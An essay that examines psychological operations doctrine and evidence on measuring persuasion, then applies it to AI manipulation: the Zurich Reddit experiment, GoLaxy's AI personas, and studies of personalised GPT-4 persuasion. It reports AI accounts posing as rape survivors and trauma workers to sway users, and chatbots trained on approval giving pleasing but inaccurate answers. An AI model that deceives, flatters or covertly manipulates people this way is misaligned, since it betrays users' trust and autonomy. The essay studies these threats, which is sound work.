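The Department of the Army had noticed a similar problem among its local employees in 1979. Some of them produced whatever they believed their American supervisors wanted, whether or not it was accurate or likely to work. Others began to see their own society from an American point of view, and so lost the local knowledge the Army had hired them for. Chatbots trained on user approval can develop the first fault, producing answers that please users whether or not they are accurate or useful.

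### Two test records

Hancock wants a pretest to establish whether people understand the message and accept its argument. The sample questions cover what the message means, what it urges people to do, whether anything in it is offensive, and how to improve it, but not whether people accept the argument. A shopkeeper could correctly report that a poster urges people to inform on insurgents and have no intention of doing so.

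One of the published test records concerns a message explaining why coalition forces were in Afghanistan. The 1979 manual had called for extensive pretesting of this subject because an audience could easily mistake the explanation for boasting. Soldiers tried the message on 31 people at a base checkpoint, and all 31 understood it. According to the record, 26 said the message urged them to be more understanding of the coalition, but 25 said it did not urge them to do anything. At least 20 people must have given both answers, which is possible if they did not count sympathy as doing something.

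The answers about improvements are harder to reconcile. The record lists 26 of the 31 people as wanting a shorter message and 23 as having no suggestions, so at least 18 must have been counted in both groups. Another 22 answers were requests to leave out the attacks of 11 September 2001. The summary calls the people who made these requests a minority, although 22 out of 31 is 71 percent. The testers recommended cutting the message to 60 seconds and explaining the attacks more thoroughly if it still mentioned them.

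The test was still useful because it showed that many listeners lost interest after 90 seconds and that the reference to the attacks was unwelcome. Neither finding depends on the exact totals.

The other record concerns an image encouraging people to give to charity during Zakat, the almsgiving that Islam requires. All 78 people tested (three interpreters, 33 shopkeepers and 42 people at a support company's compound) understood the image and said that it needed no changes. The shopkeepers' answers to another question cast doubt on this result. Asked what they would think of a sticker or water bottle with the symbol on it, all 33 said that they would like rice on the sticker, an idea they are unlikely to have had independently. The record refers to "tested groups", so the soldiers probably questioned people together and credited everyone with the same answer. They also tested the interpreters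 as a group, despite Hancock's advice.

Even with separate interviews, the result would say little about persuasion, because the image asked Muslims to do something that their religion already required.

Small, biased samples like these can catch obvious mistakes. Hancock estimates that 95 percent of women and 75 percent of men in the southern region could not read, so a few conversations would reveal that a poster full of text was useless. But such samples cannot show what share of an audience accepts an argument, which matters more for studying manipulation.

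### The testing detachment

The Joint Chiefs describe a much better equipped team in Afghanistan, the Validation Testing Evaluation Detachment. It was part of the Military Information Support Task Force, which ran psychological operations across the country. Its staff included social and behavioural scientists, media analysts, cultural advisers, geographic data specialists, an officer trained in operations research and a psychological operations planner.

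The detachment combined research on the Afghan public with intelligence on the insurgents. Staff began this work while an operation was still being planned, so that they knew the conditions before it started. As messages went out, they tracked changes through opinion surveys, news reports and intelligence estimates. When a survey produced an odd result or left a narrow question open, they could use focus groups or long interviews to investigate. A survey can show that trust in the police has fallen in a district, but people usually have to explain why in their own words.

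The account gives little detail about pretests, despite the detachment's name. It does not describe any trial of a draft message, report sample sizes, or give an example of a message that the detachment changed or stopped. The detachment was also part of the task force whose messages it evaluated, so its staff were judging their colleagues' work.

Munoz (2012), in *U.S. Military Information Operations in Afghanistan*, reviewed US psychological operations from 2001 to 2010 for the research organisation RAND and found a gap between doctrine and practice in the field. RAND considered the failure to account for cultural, social, political and religious factors a major deficiency. It recommended pretesting messages on local focus groups that closely matched the target audience. It also preferred district polls to national ones, because a national sample could misrepresent the contested areas where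 most of the target audiences lived.

RAND rated as ineffective the theme that the war on terror justified American intervention, which fits the reaction to the 11 September message at the Kandahar checkpoint. RAND's criticisms may not apply to the detachment, because the study does not cover changes after 2010 and the Joint Chiefs do not date their account. But the problems did not disappear quickly, as Munoz and Dick (2015), in *Information Operations*, were still urging the Pentagon to carry out the 2012 recommendations.

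### Who approves a message

Under the Joint Chiefs' 2014 rules, a message needs several layers of permission:

1. Planners at a regional command write a programme. Besides objectives, audiences and themes, it covers permitted media, funding, and whether the United States will admit to being the source.
2. The Joint Staff sends the programme to the Secretary of Defense's office, which consults other government departments. The secretary normally approves it as part of a larger military plan. The under secretary for policy can approve a programme submitted separately.
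3. An execute order gives the command permission to begin and names who may approve individual series. Approval of the programme alone does not authorise anyone to start.
4. Once the unit's own commander and higher staff have reviewed a series, final approval may rest with the regional command or with a commander in the field.

The unit may produce the material or carry out a psychological action only after approval. Reviewers judge whether the series is likely to achieve its objective and whether its messages and media fit together. The Joint Chiefs' description of this review does not mention pretest results, although Hancock calls testing a required part of approval. Because approval comes before production, people in a pretest presumably see a draft, which may differ from the finished item.

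Psywarrior's *Psychological Operations* cites a 2006 military briefing that allowed units to adjust approved items without seeking approval again if the messages, themes and symbols stayed the same. A reviewer can imagine most of the changes a unit would make to a poster under that rule, but would find it much harder to anticipate what an AI system might write when it rewords an approved argument for thousands of readers.

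Approval could be slow. Based on interviews with personnel who had served in Afghanistan, RAND listed long response times among the main organisational problems, though some units answered Taliban accusations quickly and well. The Joint Chiefs want approval to be rapid and uncomplicated, with authority at the lowest practical level. In their example from Afghanistan, the task force went directly to the deputy chief of staff at the US headquarters there for approval of its products.

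Speed mattered because, in Hancock's experience, Afghans often found the first account of an event the most credible. A unit could lose its audience if it waited for a proper test, but might release something confusing or offensive if it didn't.

Approval also creates records, so anyone investigating a suspected AI campaign can look for sign-offs as well as audience data and trial runs.

### Attribution, deception and covert action

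Psychological operations must target foreign audiences, but a broadcast or an online post can also reach other people, so the Joint Chiefs require each programme to consider exposure to unintended audiences. In peacetime, the US ambassador can restrict psychological operations in a country. International law forbids perfidy, or exploiting an enemy's trust in the protections of the law of war, for example by pretending to surrender. Messages must also comply with US copyright law.

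The United States can acknowledge that it is the source of a message immediately, after a delay, or not at all, depending on what the programme permits. An allied government can put its name to the message if it agrees. Federal law treats an activity meant to influence conditions abroad as covert action if the government intends to hide its role, and covert action requires a formal finding by the president. The law exempts traditional military activities. The Joint Chiefs do not explain where that exemption ends, but they note that the military's standing instruction on psychological operations does not authorise covert ones. A commander may therefore have permission to leave the American name off a leaflet without having permission to run a covert campaign.

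The rules on truthfulness also leave room for judgement. In a 1979 manual, the Department of the Army banned lying and false testimonials as propaganda techniques, but allowed "highly selective" testimonials and presenting only the facts that supported the argument. The manual also describes spreading misinformation to support battlefield deception, within the law of war. False news of a ceasefire was forbidden. The 2014 publication also allows psychological operations to support military deception, after commanders weigh the likely benefit against a possible loss of credibility.

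A message built entirely from carefully chosen facts can still mislead, but a reviewer who checks only for false statements would approve it. A test for AI manipulation therefore has to cover what the system left out as well as whether its statements were accurate.

### The campaign against a Chinese vaccine

In June 2024, Reuters reported that the US military had secretly tried to discredit China's Sinovac COVID-19 vaccine in the Philippines. The campaign ran from 2020 into 2021 and used fake social media accounts that posed as Filipinos. It later expanded to Muslim audiences in Central Asia and the Middle East, with posts suggesting that Chinese vaccines might contain pork gelatin and so be forbidden under Islamic law. A senior Defense Department official acknowledged to Reuters that the military had disparaged the vaccine.

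The 2014 doctrine relied on consultation with other departments to bring in people who knew a country and might foresee harm. According to Reuters, State Department officials responsible for the region did object to this campaign, but commanders went ahead under a secret order, signed by the defense secretary in 2019, that let them act without the officials' agreement.

The fake accounts hid the American role from their readers, which fits the general description of covert action. Whether the campaign was legally covert action depends on whether it counted as a traditional military activity, and the rules may have changed between 2014 and 2020.

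A pretest like those in Kandahar might not have caught the problem, because a message that frightens people away from a useful vaccine can be clear and inoffensive, and people in a sample might have no changes to suggest. The programme format in the 2014 publication includes a heading for risks to the Defense Department and the US government, but none for risks to the audience's health. For themes to avoid, planners must also list any harm that might follow if an audience accepted them, but the guidance does not specify whose harm to consider.

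## Measuring effects, from surrender leaflets to online campaigns

When a psychological operations unit finishes a campaign, it knows how many leaflets it dropped and how many hours of radio it broadcast. It may learn little about the audience from these measures of performance, even when the numbers are enormous. By one estimate, the United States and South Vietnam dropped about 50 billion leaflets during the Vietnam War. About 122,000 Viet Cong military personnel accepted the South Vietnamese government's offer of amnesty, but by mid-1971 only about 1,200 North Vietnamese soldiers had. The campaign targeted both forces, so the number of leaflets can't explain the difference.

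Measures of effectiveness track the audience instead, but officials disagree about which results count as effectiveness. Suppose a survey finds that more people have noticed a US message since it went out. The Joint Staff's *JP 3-13*, a public manual on information operations that predates the closed 2022 one, counts this result as performance because it shows only that the message reached people. *Measuring Information Effects* (Bragg 2021), an account of a workshop held for the Joint Staff, counts the number of tweets as performance but the survey result as effectiveness. The U.S. Army's 2024 manual would treat the survey result as progress towards the first of six stages, not as success. A claim that a campaign was "effective" could rest on any of these standards.

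### Deciding what counts as success

In the last of the Army's eight steps of audience analysis, analysts turn a broad question into one that someone in the field could answer. In the Army's example, they replace a question about how many citizens vote with one about what percentage of voting-age Blue Tribe men in the town of Patriotsville vote. A good question is about something observers can see or hear and count, and it usually specifies a place and a period.

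Analysts also need a baseline, the level before the operation starts, and a threshold, the result that will count as success. A threshold can be relative, such as 20 percent fewer attacks, or fixed, such as no more than two attacks a week. Choosing the threshold in advance helps, because a planner who waits for the results can usually find some measure that improved.

The Army accepts only behaviour as proof that a unit has achieved its supporting psychological objective. Its psychological operations aim to change what people do, so a more favourable opinion is at best a step towards that. People answering a survey may also want to please the person asking, as in the Kandahar pretests. But behaviour can be ambiguous too. A man at a political rally may have come to cheer or to protest, and the Army uses surveys to find out which.

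A standard that counts only changes in behavior suits an army that wants votes or desertions, but it is too narrow for detecting manipulation. If a chatbot manipulates someone into distrusting a good doctor, that person is worse off even before missing an appointment.

### A target of 45 or 80 percent

The psychological objective in Patriotsville is more support for the government, and the supporting psychological objective is for more Blue Tribe men to vote. The second could be met without the first, since the men could turn out in large numbers to vote against the government. In the past, 30 percent of them voted, and the Army sets the threshold at a "50% increase over baseline".

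A 50 percent increase from the 30 percent baseline could mean a turnout target of 45 percent (30 × 1.5) or, if the increase is in percentage points, 80 percent (30 + 50). In a town with 10,000 eligible men, those targets are 4,500 and 8,000 voters. If turnout doubled to 60 percent, the staff could not say whether they had succeeded.

A percentage change is usually read as relative to the starting figure, and the Army's next example supports that reading, because a 50 percent decrease from eight deaths can only mean a drop to four. But the Army also sets a threshold for each of the six stages on the way to voting, and the threshold for the last stage is 80 percent.

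| Stage | What analysts look for | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Men publicly discuss the election | 50% more discussion on social media over two months |
| Understanding | Men accept campaign or election materials | 30% of the audience presented with materials |
| Attitude | Men publicly express positive views of the election | 60% of their election-related social media engagements are positive |
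| Preference | Men attend an election or political rally | Under 10% of those attending are there to protest |
| Intention | Men register to vote | 70% register |
| Behaviour | Men vote | 80% vote |

An 80 percent target fits the percentage-point reading, but then the 70 percent registration threshold is too low. If only registered men can vote, planners who stopped working on registration at 70 percent would have capped turnout at 70 percent. Perhaps the Army meant that 80 percent of the registered men should vote, but that would be 56 percent of the audience (0.8 × 0.7), which matches neither reading of the original threshold.

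Planners could also meet several of the earlier thresholds without making anyone more likely to vote. The Blue Tribe men already publicly question whether the government is legitimate and can hold a safe election, so a rise in discussion might only mean more complaints. The 30 percent figure is a measure of performance, because presenting people with materials is the unit's own work. The attitude threshold counts social media engagements rather than people, so a few enthusiasts who post all day could meet it.

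This is a teaching example, and a competent officer would probably notice the conflict between 70 and 80 percent. The mistakes still matter because a real team uses the thresholds to decide when to move to the next stage and when to report success.

### Counting deaths instead of behaviour

The Army's other example returns to the adolescents who collect explosives. The operation is meant to reduce their attempts, but the final measure is again an outcome, the number who die, instead of the behaviour. Eight died in the previous six months, and success means a 50 percent decrease over the next six. The Army concedes that a decrease in the behaviour is hard to measure and uses deaths as an indirect sign of it, which is understandable because nobody can observe every attempt.

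But deaths could fall for other reasons. Disposal teams might clear the most dangerous sites, or the adolescents might collect as many explosives as before but get better at handling them.

Deaths could also fall by chance. If they happen independently and average eight every six months, there is about a one in ten chance of seeing four or fewer in any six-month period, even if nothing has changed. If eight was an unusually high total and the true average is six, the chance is more than one in four. Explosions that kill several friends at once would make the totals vary even more. Analysts could reduce the problem by using a baseline that covers several years or by counting something more common than deaths, such as injuries.

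Some of the earlier thresholds are also weak. The Army takes attendance at a safety class as a sign of understanding, but people can attend a class without understanding it. The awareness threshold requires 80 percent of the adolescents to know that there are unexploded munitions in their area, but they presumably know this already, since they are collecting explosives from the munitions to sell.

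### What a comparison group adds

Suppose turnout in Patriotsville rises from 30 to 45 percent. On the relative reading, the operation has succeeded. But suppose turnout also rose from 30 to 42 percent in a similar town that received no messages. Then something else, perhaps better security or a popular candidate, probably accounts for 12 of the 15 points, and the messages for three at most. The baseline shows how much turnout changed, and the comparison group gives an estimate of how much it would have changed without the messages.

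The estimate depends on how alike the towns are. If planners sent messages to Patriotsville because its residents already seemed keen to vote, turnout there might have risen faster even without the messages. With enough towns, planners can solve this by choosing at random which ones receive messages, so that the two groups differ only by chance.

Doctrine recognises the problem but does little to solve it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that rival messages and unexpected events also shape an audience's behaviour, and advise planners to combine intelligence, polls, focus groups and other sources. Combining sources protects well against a faulty poll, but it does not identify a cause, because every source could show that turnout rose without showing why.

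The Joint Staff gives conflicting advice on measuring effects in *JP 3-13*. It first describes measures of performance and effectiveness as a way to establish that an activity directly caused an effect. A page later, it tells planners to look for correlations because causes are too hard to prove. The military has manuals for predicting the damage a given munition will do, but the Joint Staff does not think anyone can predict the effect of a message in the same way. In its example, a traffic accident involving a US service member could reduce public support even if the messages were working.

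Correlations may be enough for a forecast. If registrations usually rise before turnout does, a commander can use them to predict turnout without knowing why either is rising. But to decide whether to pay for another million leaflets, the commander needs to know whether the last million had any effect.

As with the Guatemalan broadcasts, the Joint Chiefs' success story from Afghanistan includes no comparison group. The task force there set out to discredit the insurgents' version of the war, and reports afterwards described confused fighters, many of whom left and chose not to fight. The Joint Chiefs don't say how many left, or how many usually left at that time of year. Combat troops and intelligence operations were also part of the effort.

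### Surrender leaflets in the Gulf War

The 1991 Gulf War is probably the most popular example of successful psychological operations. The US-led coalition dropped about 29 million leaflets on Iraqi forces in and around Kuwait, and about 85,000 Iraqis surrendered during the 100-hour ground campaign. *PSYOP in Desert Shield Storm and Urban Freedom* credits the messages with persuading more than 87,000 Iraqis to surrender and about 44 percent of the Iraqi army to desert.

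The best evidence for the leaflets is a survey of about 250 Iraqi prisoners after the war:

| Medium | Prisoners exposed to it | Prisoners who believed it | Prisoners who said it influenced their surrender or desertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflets | 98% | 88% | 70% |
| Radio | 58% | 46% | 34% |
| Loudspeakers | 34% | 18% | 16% |

The leaflets lead partly because they reached more people. Among prisoners exposed to each medium, about 71 percent credited the leaflets with some influence, compared with 59 percent for radio and 47 percent for loudspeakers.

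Later accounts overstated these findings. Psywarrior's *Gulf War Facts on the Effectiveness of PSYOP* quotes a 1997 essay by Jeffrey Jones, who had commanded a psychological operations battalion in the war, and Jack Summe. According to the essay, 98 percent of prisoners had seen or possessed leaflets and had done what they urged, but in the survey 98 percent is only the share who had been exposed to them. The essay also reports that 80 percent of radio listeners followed the broadcasts' instructions. That is close to the 79 percent of listeners in the survey who believed the broadcasts, and well above the share who said the broadcasts influenced them. Elsewhere on the page, Psywarrior applies the 98 percent to all 300,000 Iraqi troops, although most of the prisoners came from front-line infantry divisions, where the leaflets were most concentrated.

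Even the original figures are seriously flawed, because everyone surveyed was a prisoner. Nobody interviewed the soldiers who fought on or went home. If 98 percent of them had also seen leaflets, seeing one would not predict surrender. The army questioning the prisoners also controlled their food and shelter, and they could easily please it by saying its leaflets had persuaded them.

Bombing and hunger are the main rival explanations for the surrenders. Coalition aircraft flew more than 35,000 attack sorties against targets in the theatre before the ground war, and destroyed so many supply trucks that many units went from three meals a day to one. The front-line infantry suffered the worst shortages and also received the most leaflets, so comparing heavily and lightly leafleted units would not separate the effect of the leaflets from that of the shortages.

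The coalition also deliberately combined leaflets and broadcasts with bombing. It used them to warn six infantry divisions that B-52s would strike the next day. After the strikes, it dropped more leaflets reminding the survivors that it had kept its promise and would be back. A soldier who then surrendered may have been responding to a leaflet he believed only because of the bombs, so it makes little sense to attribute a separate share of his decision to the leaflet.

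The claim about desertion is weaker still. Perhaps 160,000 of the roughly 400,000 Iraqi soldiers in the theatre deserted before the ground war began. That proportion is similar to the 44 percent in the essays, but it is a share of the troops in the theatre, not of the whole army. Iraqi commanders were already worried about desertion in September 1990, months before the seven-week leaflet campaign. The coalition messages that named a destination directed deserters to Saudi Arabia, but the great majority went home to Iraq. The Iraqi government had threatened to detain the relatives of anyone who crossed the border, and many soldiers feared the minefields in between.

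The leaflets probably helped soldiers who had already decided to give up. They explained how to approach coalition lines and promised food and decent treatment, which the coalition mostly provided. Many prisoners surrendered with their leaflets, despite the risk of carrying them. Some reported that officers buried anyone caught with one up to the neck in sand for an hour, then beat him. A soldier might take that risk because he wanted a safe-conduct pass, even if the leaflet had not persuaded him of anything about the war.

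One episode gives better evidence of cause because the request was specific. According to Psywarrior, a helicopter flew around Faylaka Island, broadcasting instructions by loudspeaker for the Iraqi garrison to surrender in formation at the radio tower the next day. The following day, 1,405 Iraqis were standing there in formation. They are unlikely to have chosen that time and place by themselves. But the broadcast may only have organised a surrender that was coming anyway, since the coalition had isolated the island and armed helicopters were escorting the loudspeaker helicopter.

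Intelligence officers had the same difficulty in the Second World War. According to *Leaflet Propaganda in World War II*, they could very rarely watch how a particular enemy unit behaved after receiving a leaflet. They relied instead on what prisoners carried and remembered, and on how much effort German propagandists spent answering particular leaflets. The 1997 essay uses similar evidence when it counts the confiscation of Iraqi soldiers' radios as a sign of success. Confiscation shows that Iraqi commanders worried about the broadcasts, though their worry may have been unfounded.

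### Radio messages to the Lord's Resistance Army

Armand, Atwell and Gomes (2020) had a much better way to separate the effects of messages from other influences. In *The Reach of Radio*, they studied FM broadcasts that urged members of the Lord's Resistance Army to come home. This rebel group began in northern Uganda in the late 1980s under Joseph Kony and later spread into the Democratic Republic of Congo, South Sudan and the Central African Republic. It abducted children and made them fight. Many members were afraid to leave, both because the group killed people it suspected of disloyalty and because they expected their home villages to reject them.

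Some broadcasts explained Uganda's amnesty and how to surrender safely. In others, parents told their children that they would be welcome, or former fighters described their lives since leaving. Nineteen stations carried these programmes at some point between 2008 and 2015.

Fighters who listened may already have wanted to leave, so comparing them with fighters who didn't listen would be misleading. Comparing places with and without a station has a similar problem, since organisers may have built stations where they expected defections. *Using Electromagnetic Signal Propagation Models for Radio and Television Broadcasts* describes a way around both problems. Signal strength depends on the transmitter and the terrain, so a hill can leave one valley with clear reception and its neighbour with almost none, regardless of what people there want.

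For their working paper *The Reach of Radio*, Armand, Atwell and Gomes (2018) asked station operators when they had broadcast the messages and with what equipment. They used the answers to estimate coverage each year in squares of land 14 kilometres on a side. They then followed each square over time as stations opened or expanded, which removed the effect of anything permanent about a place, such as its distance from a border. Fighters could hear more minutes of messages a day where the signals of several stations happened to overlap, and the researchers used these differences as well.

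In the working paper, an extra 20 minutes of messages a day across a whole square reduced deaths by 3 percent and increased returns from the group by 1 percent. Attacks on civilians and clashes with security forces fell by about 1 percent. Small doses had almost no effect, while more than an hour a day cut deaths by nearly 15 percent and raised returns by 6 percent. Abductions didn't change significantly. Looting increased, probably because the shrinking group had more trouble feeding itself, so the policy harmed some villages even though it saved lives overall. Measuring only defections would not have revealed the increase in looting.

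The American Economic Association's *Rebel radio* (2020) gives the published version's totals as about 1,151 fewer deaths and 297 of the 2,073 recorded returns. The working paper had estimated between 2,222 and 2,586 fewer deaths and 520 returns. The totals fell by roughly half between two versions of the same study, so a design that separates cause from coincidence can still leave a lot of doubt about the size of an effect.

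The study also allows a rare check on people's accounts of their own reasons. Invisible Children, an American charity that helped build and expand the stations, reported that 89 percent of returnees called the messages influential in their decision to escape. The published estimate is that the messages caused 14 percent of returns. Both figures could be right, because a fighter can truthfully call a message influential and still have been likely to leave without it. But treating the 89 percent as the share of returns the messages caused would exaggerate their effect about sixfold. The 70 percent of Iraqi prisoners who credited leaflets were answering a similar question, so that figure may also overstate the leaflets' effect.

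The 14 percent figure may understate the effect. Armand and colleagues surveyed former members and found that 73 percent had listened to the radio while with the group, and 94 percent had heard other members discussing the broadcasts. Fighters who heard about the amnesty could have told others in places with poor reception, which would shrink the measured difference between those places and places with good reception.

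The opposite worry is that open ground with good reception may also have become easier for troops to patrol as the military campaign grew. The researchers allowed for changes in military activity, mobile phone coverage and general radio coverage. They also tested their method on imaginary stations placed at random on the map and found no effect on the conflict. This makes it less likely that the method finds false effects, but it can't rule out another change that occurred only around the real stations.

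The broadcasts also worked better when the world price of cotton rose and worse when the price of groundnuts rose. The researchers couldn't determine why.

The study provides little evidence about manipulation. The amnesty was real, and fighters who wanted to leave needed to know about it and how to surrender, so much of the effect could have come from useful information. The appeals from parents were emotional, but they also gave fighters relevant news about how their families felt. Twenty minutes a day of manipulative messages might not have the same effect.

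### Covert accounts that few people noticed

Online campaigns should be easier to measure, since platforms count every like and follower. *Unheard Voice*, an August 2022 report by Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, analysed accounts that Twitter and Meta had removed for manipulating their platforms. The accounts promoted the interests of the United States and its allies in Central Asia and the Middle East and criticised Russia, China and Iran. Many used invented people with computer-generated faces or posed as independent news outlets. Neither company named a responsible organisation, but Meta traced the accounts it removed to the United States, and Twitter listed the United States and Britain as the presumed countries of origin.

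The main Twitter dataset covered 299,566 tweets from 146 accounts, some of which belonged to an openly acknowledged US government programme. Meta's dataset covered 39 Facebook profiles, 16 pages, two groups and 26 Instagram accounts. The average tweet received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets. Only 19 percent of the covert accounts and pages had more than 1,000 followers. Some of those followers may have been fake, because several Facebook pages gained thousands within weeks and then lost many of them, possibly when Facebook deleted bogus accounts.

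The two most-followed accounts in the Twitter data openly declared a connection to the US military, which suggests that hiding the source did not guarantee a larger audience. This isn't a fair comparison of open and disguised accounts, however, since the open ones may have had more money or more time to grow.

Two videos from the fake news outlets attracted hundreds of thousands of views on Facebook. One was about Kyrgyzstan's reported ban on Russian war symbols, which fitted the campaign's themes. The other showed an Uzbek farmer growing apricots and watermelons in the desert. In a report to a commander, the farming video's view count would make it look like one of the campaign's greatest successes, even though it had little to do with those themes.

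The engagement figures make a large effect unlikely, but they don't measure it. Many people read posts without liking them, and someone could like a post about Russia without changing any opinion. Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory did not know what the audience believed beforehand and had no comparison group that had not seen the posts. They could study only accounts that the platforms had caught and shared with them, so a more skilful campaign might still be running.

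For threat models, post volume is a poor guide to danger. The Central Asian accounts posted almost 200 times a day in their busiest periods and still gained little traction. An AI system could write 20,000 posts a day at low cost, but that would raise the measure of performance without necessarily persuading anyone. But low engagement doesn't make a campaign safe to ignore, since one false warning could do harm if it reached the right few hundred people.

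### Why commanders seldom have a comparison group

Commanders have some good reasons for not running experiments. To have a comparison group in the Gulf War, the coalition would have had to leave some Iraqi units without instructions on how to surrender, and soldiers on both sides might have died as a result. Messages also spread, so they may soon reach the comparison group. And planners target the audiences most likely to yield, so the people they leave out make a poor comparison group.

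Other obstacles are avoidable. In *JP 3-13*, the Joint Staff blames most measurement failures on planners, who set unmeasurable objectives, collect no baseline, or never arrange for anyone to gather the data. Because a baseline has to come first, Bragg recommends long-term study of populations before any particular operation begins. Such study is hard to arrange when funding is tied to a project. Bragg's example is the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which coordinated work against foreign propaganda. It could require the regional bureaus it funded to evaluate their programmes, but it could not tell them how. The organisations doing the work could collect data only while their funding lasted, and they mostly recorded their own output.

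Incentives are also a problem. The specialists at Bragg's workshop expected that, without clear goals, staff would choose whichever measures helped their careers. They thought planners should not assess their own plans, and the Joint Staff also prefers separate analysts. The testing detachment in Afghanistan only partly met this standard. Even independent analysts need the operation to include a comparison, because they can't create one afterward.

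When a campaign can't start everywhere at once, planners could get a comparison group with little extra effort. The stations in central Africa began broadcasting at different times, which let researchers compare places even though nobody had planned an experiment. Commanders could draw lots to decide which districts receive messages first. Every district would eventually receive them, and the later ones would serve as a comparison group until then. This would work for mine warnings or election information, but probably not for messages aimed at an enemy battalion that might attack tomorrow.

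AI developers can measure persuasion much more easily because they can randomly assign volunteers to different versions of a system, as Google DeepMind has done in its manipulation experiments. They therefore don't have to rely on people's own accounts of what persuaded them.

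## AI that tailors messages to individual readers

The U.S. Army's analysts complete seven steps of research on an audience before deciding how to measure a result. This makes sense only if knowing the audience makes influence work. AI reduces the work enough to make such research practical for one person at a time. Major Austin Coombs, a U.S. psychological operations officer, argued in an essay for the Modern War Institute that AI analysis would help teams develop "more precision-based messaging efforts".

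Researchers can test this by giving a model a reader's profile in some conversations but not in others, then comparing the results. Two cases outside the laboratory show how such profiling is used.

### The Reddit experiment

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich joined these discussions through AI-run accounts without telling the other users.

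*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), which summarises the results, describes three versions of the AI's replies. In the generic version, the model saw only the post. In the personalised version, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The third version came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas, to match the forum's style. For every reply, the system wrote 16 drafts and a model picked the best in a knockout tournament, which worked as a kind of pretest. A researcher reviewed the comments for harmful or unethical content.

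Personalised replies earned a delta 18.0 percent of the time, generic replies 16.8 percent and style-matched replies 9.0 percent, compared with 2.7 percent for ordinary users' comments. The Decoder reported that the personalised AI was the most persuasive, but it led the generic version by only 1.2 percentage points. The analysis covered 478 posts, so that lead amounts to roughly two deltas if the three groups were about equal in size. By a rough calculation, the true effect of personalisation could be anywhere from a 7-point decrease to a 9-point increase in the share of replies that earned a delta.

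The comparison with ordinary users is also unfair, partly because the AI accounts posted false personal details. According to 404 Media, some claimed to be rape survivors, to work with trauma patients, or to be Black people opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. Readers may have given their arguments extra weight because of these invented experiences. The human reviewers evidently let these comments through.

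The style-matched replies performed poorly, but they came from a different model, which may have argued less well. Their results therefore may not count against the doctrine's emphasis on local customs.

Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported criticism that users had not given informed consent. The university stood by its approval of the study but issued a warning to the lead researcher. Reddit made legal demands, and the researchers abandoned the project.

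### What the GoLaxy documents establish

Defense One (2025) reports that a research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the Beijing company GoLaxy in 2010. In April 2025, Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University received a link to 399 pages that appeared to be GoLaxy's internal documents. The Vanderbilt Institute of National Security (2025) released them that September, and anyone can check the wording in Goldstein and Benson's archive, *The GoLaxy Documents*.

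The best-documented part is GoLaxy's profiling. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported that the company had profiled at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 US politicians and opinion leaders. Goldstein and the political scientist Brett Benson, writing in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), described profiles of more than 5,000 Taiwanese accounts, and maps of government institutions that recorded their political leanings, attitudes to China and GPS coordinates. GoLaxy also recommended using networks of fake accounts to exploit divisions between Taiwan's parties, which is evidence of intent but does not show that anyone followed the advice.

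Other passages read like a company's description of its own product, presenting AI personas that mimic real people, adapt in real time and avoid detection. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* called the personas "already operational" and quoted Benson, who had been sceptical at first, describing their adaptability as "spooky". But The Record and Benson were both relying on GoLaxy's account of what its personas could do, and a firm looking for government contracts has an incentive to exaggerate.

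The documents' dates are another reason for caution. Most are undated, and most of the dated ones are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, according to a New York Times report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. The personas supposedly used DeepSeek's open-source reasoning model, which came out in January 2025, so most of the dated documents are too old to describe that system.

GoLaxy denied building a bot network, profiling people psychologically or doing any election-related work. It also removed references to its national security work from its website after the Times contacted it, which makes the denial less convincing but doesn't show that the personas worked. Axios could not verify the documents, and Defense One found no public confirmation that the government directly controlled the firm. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence*, which also draws on procurement records, places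 GoLaxy in a wider Chinese industry that monitors and shapes public opinion. There is clearly a market for such services, regardless of how well GoLaxy's own product works.

Goldstein and Benson thought the firm's active deployments had been confined to the Indo-Pacific. The American files are therefore evidence of target audience analysis, but not of a campaign against the people in them. A count of profiles or personas is only a measure of performance. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) treats it as an open question whether foreign campaigns that use AI change public opinion at all.

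### Does a profile help?

Early experiments favoured tailoring. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages to suit people's psychological traits. According to *I understand your perspective* (2026), the personalised messages were significantly more persuasive than non-personalised ones.

The most quoted figure comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated topics such as school uniforms for about ten minutes against either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. Some opponents of each kind received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that a participant moved towards the opponent's view were 81.2 percent higher than with a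 human opponent who didn't have them.

That figure combines the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and the effect of the profile. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the profile isolates the profile's effect. The original article reported that the difference between the two was statistically significant, but in September 2026 Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues published *Author Correction* (2026), which disclosed a calculation error. After correction, the profile raised the odds by an estimated 48.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a 2.9 percent decrease to a 127.6 percent increase, so the data are consistent with both no effect and a large one.

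A month after the correction, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) still cited the larger figure, 81.2 percent, as the gain over a persuader without personal data. It gave this figure as the reason for personalising every persuasive text in its experiment.

A much larger study found a small effect. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults in the UK talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers tried three kinds of personalisation:

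- They put the participant's starting opinion, and the participant's own explanation of it, into the model's instructions.
- They trained models on past conversations that came with this information and nine demographic and political facts.
- They used a second model, trained on the same information, to choose the reply most likely to persuade that particular person.

Personalisation added 0.43 percentage points on average, and no method added more than one point in any experiment. The average condition moved people by 9.4 points, so personalisation accounted for about a twentieth of that shift.

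### Why the results conflict

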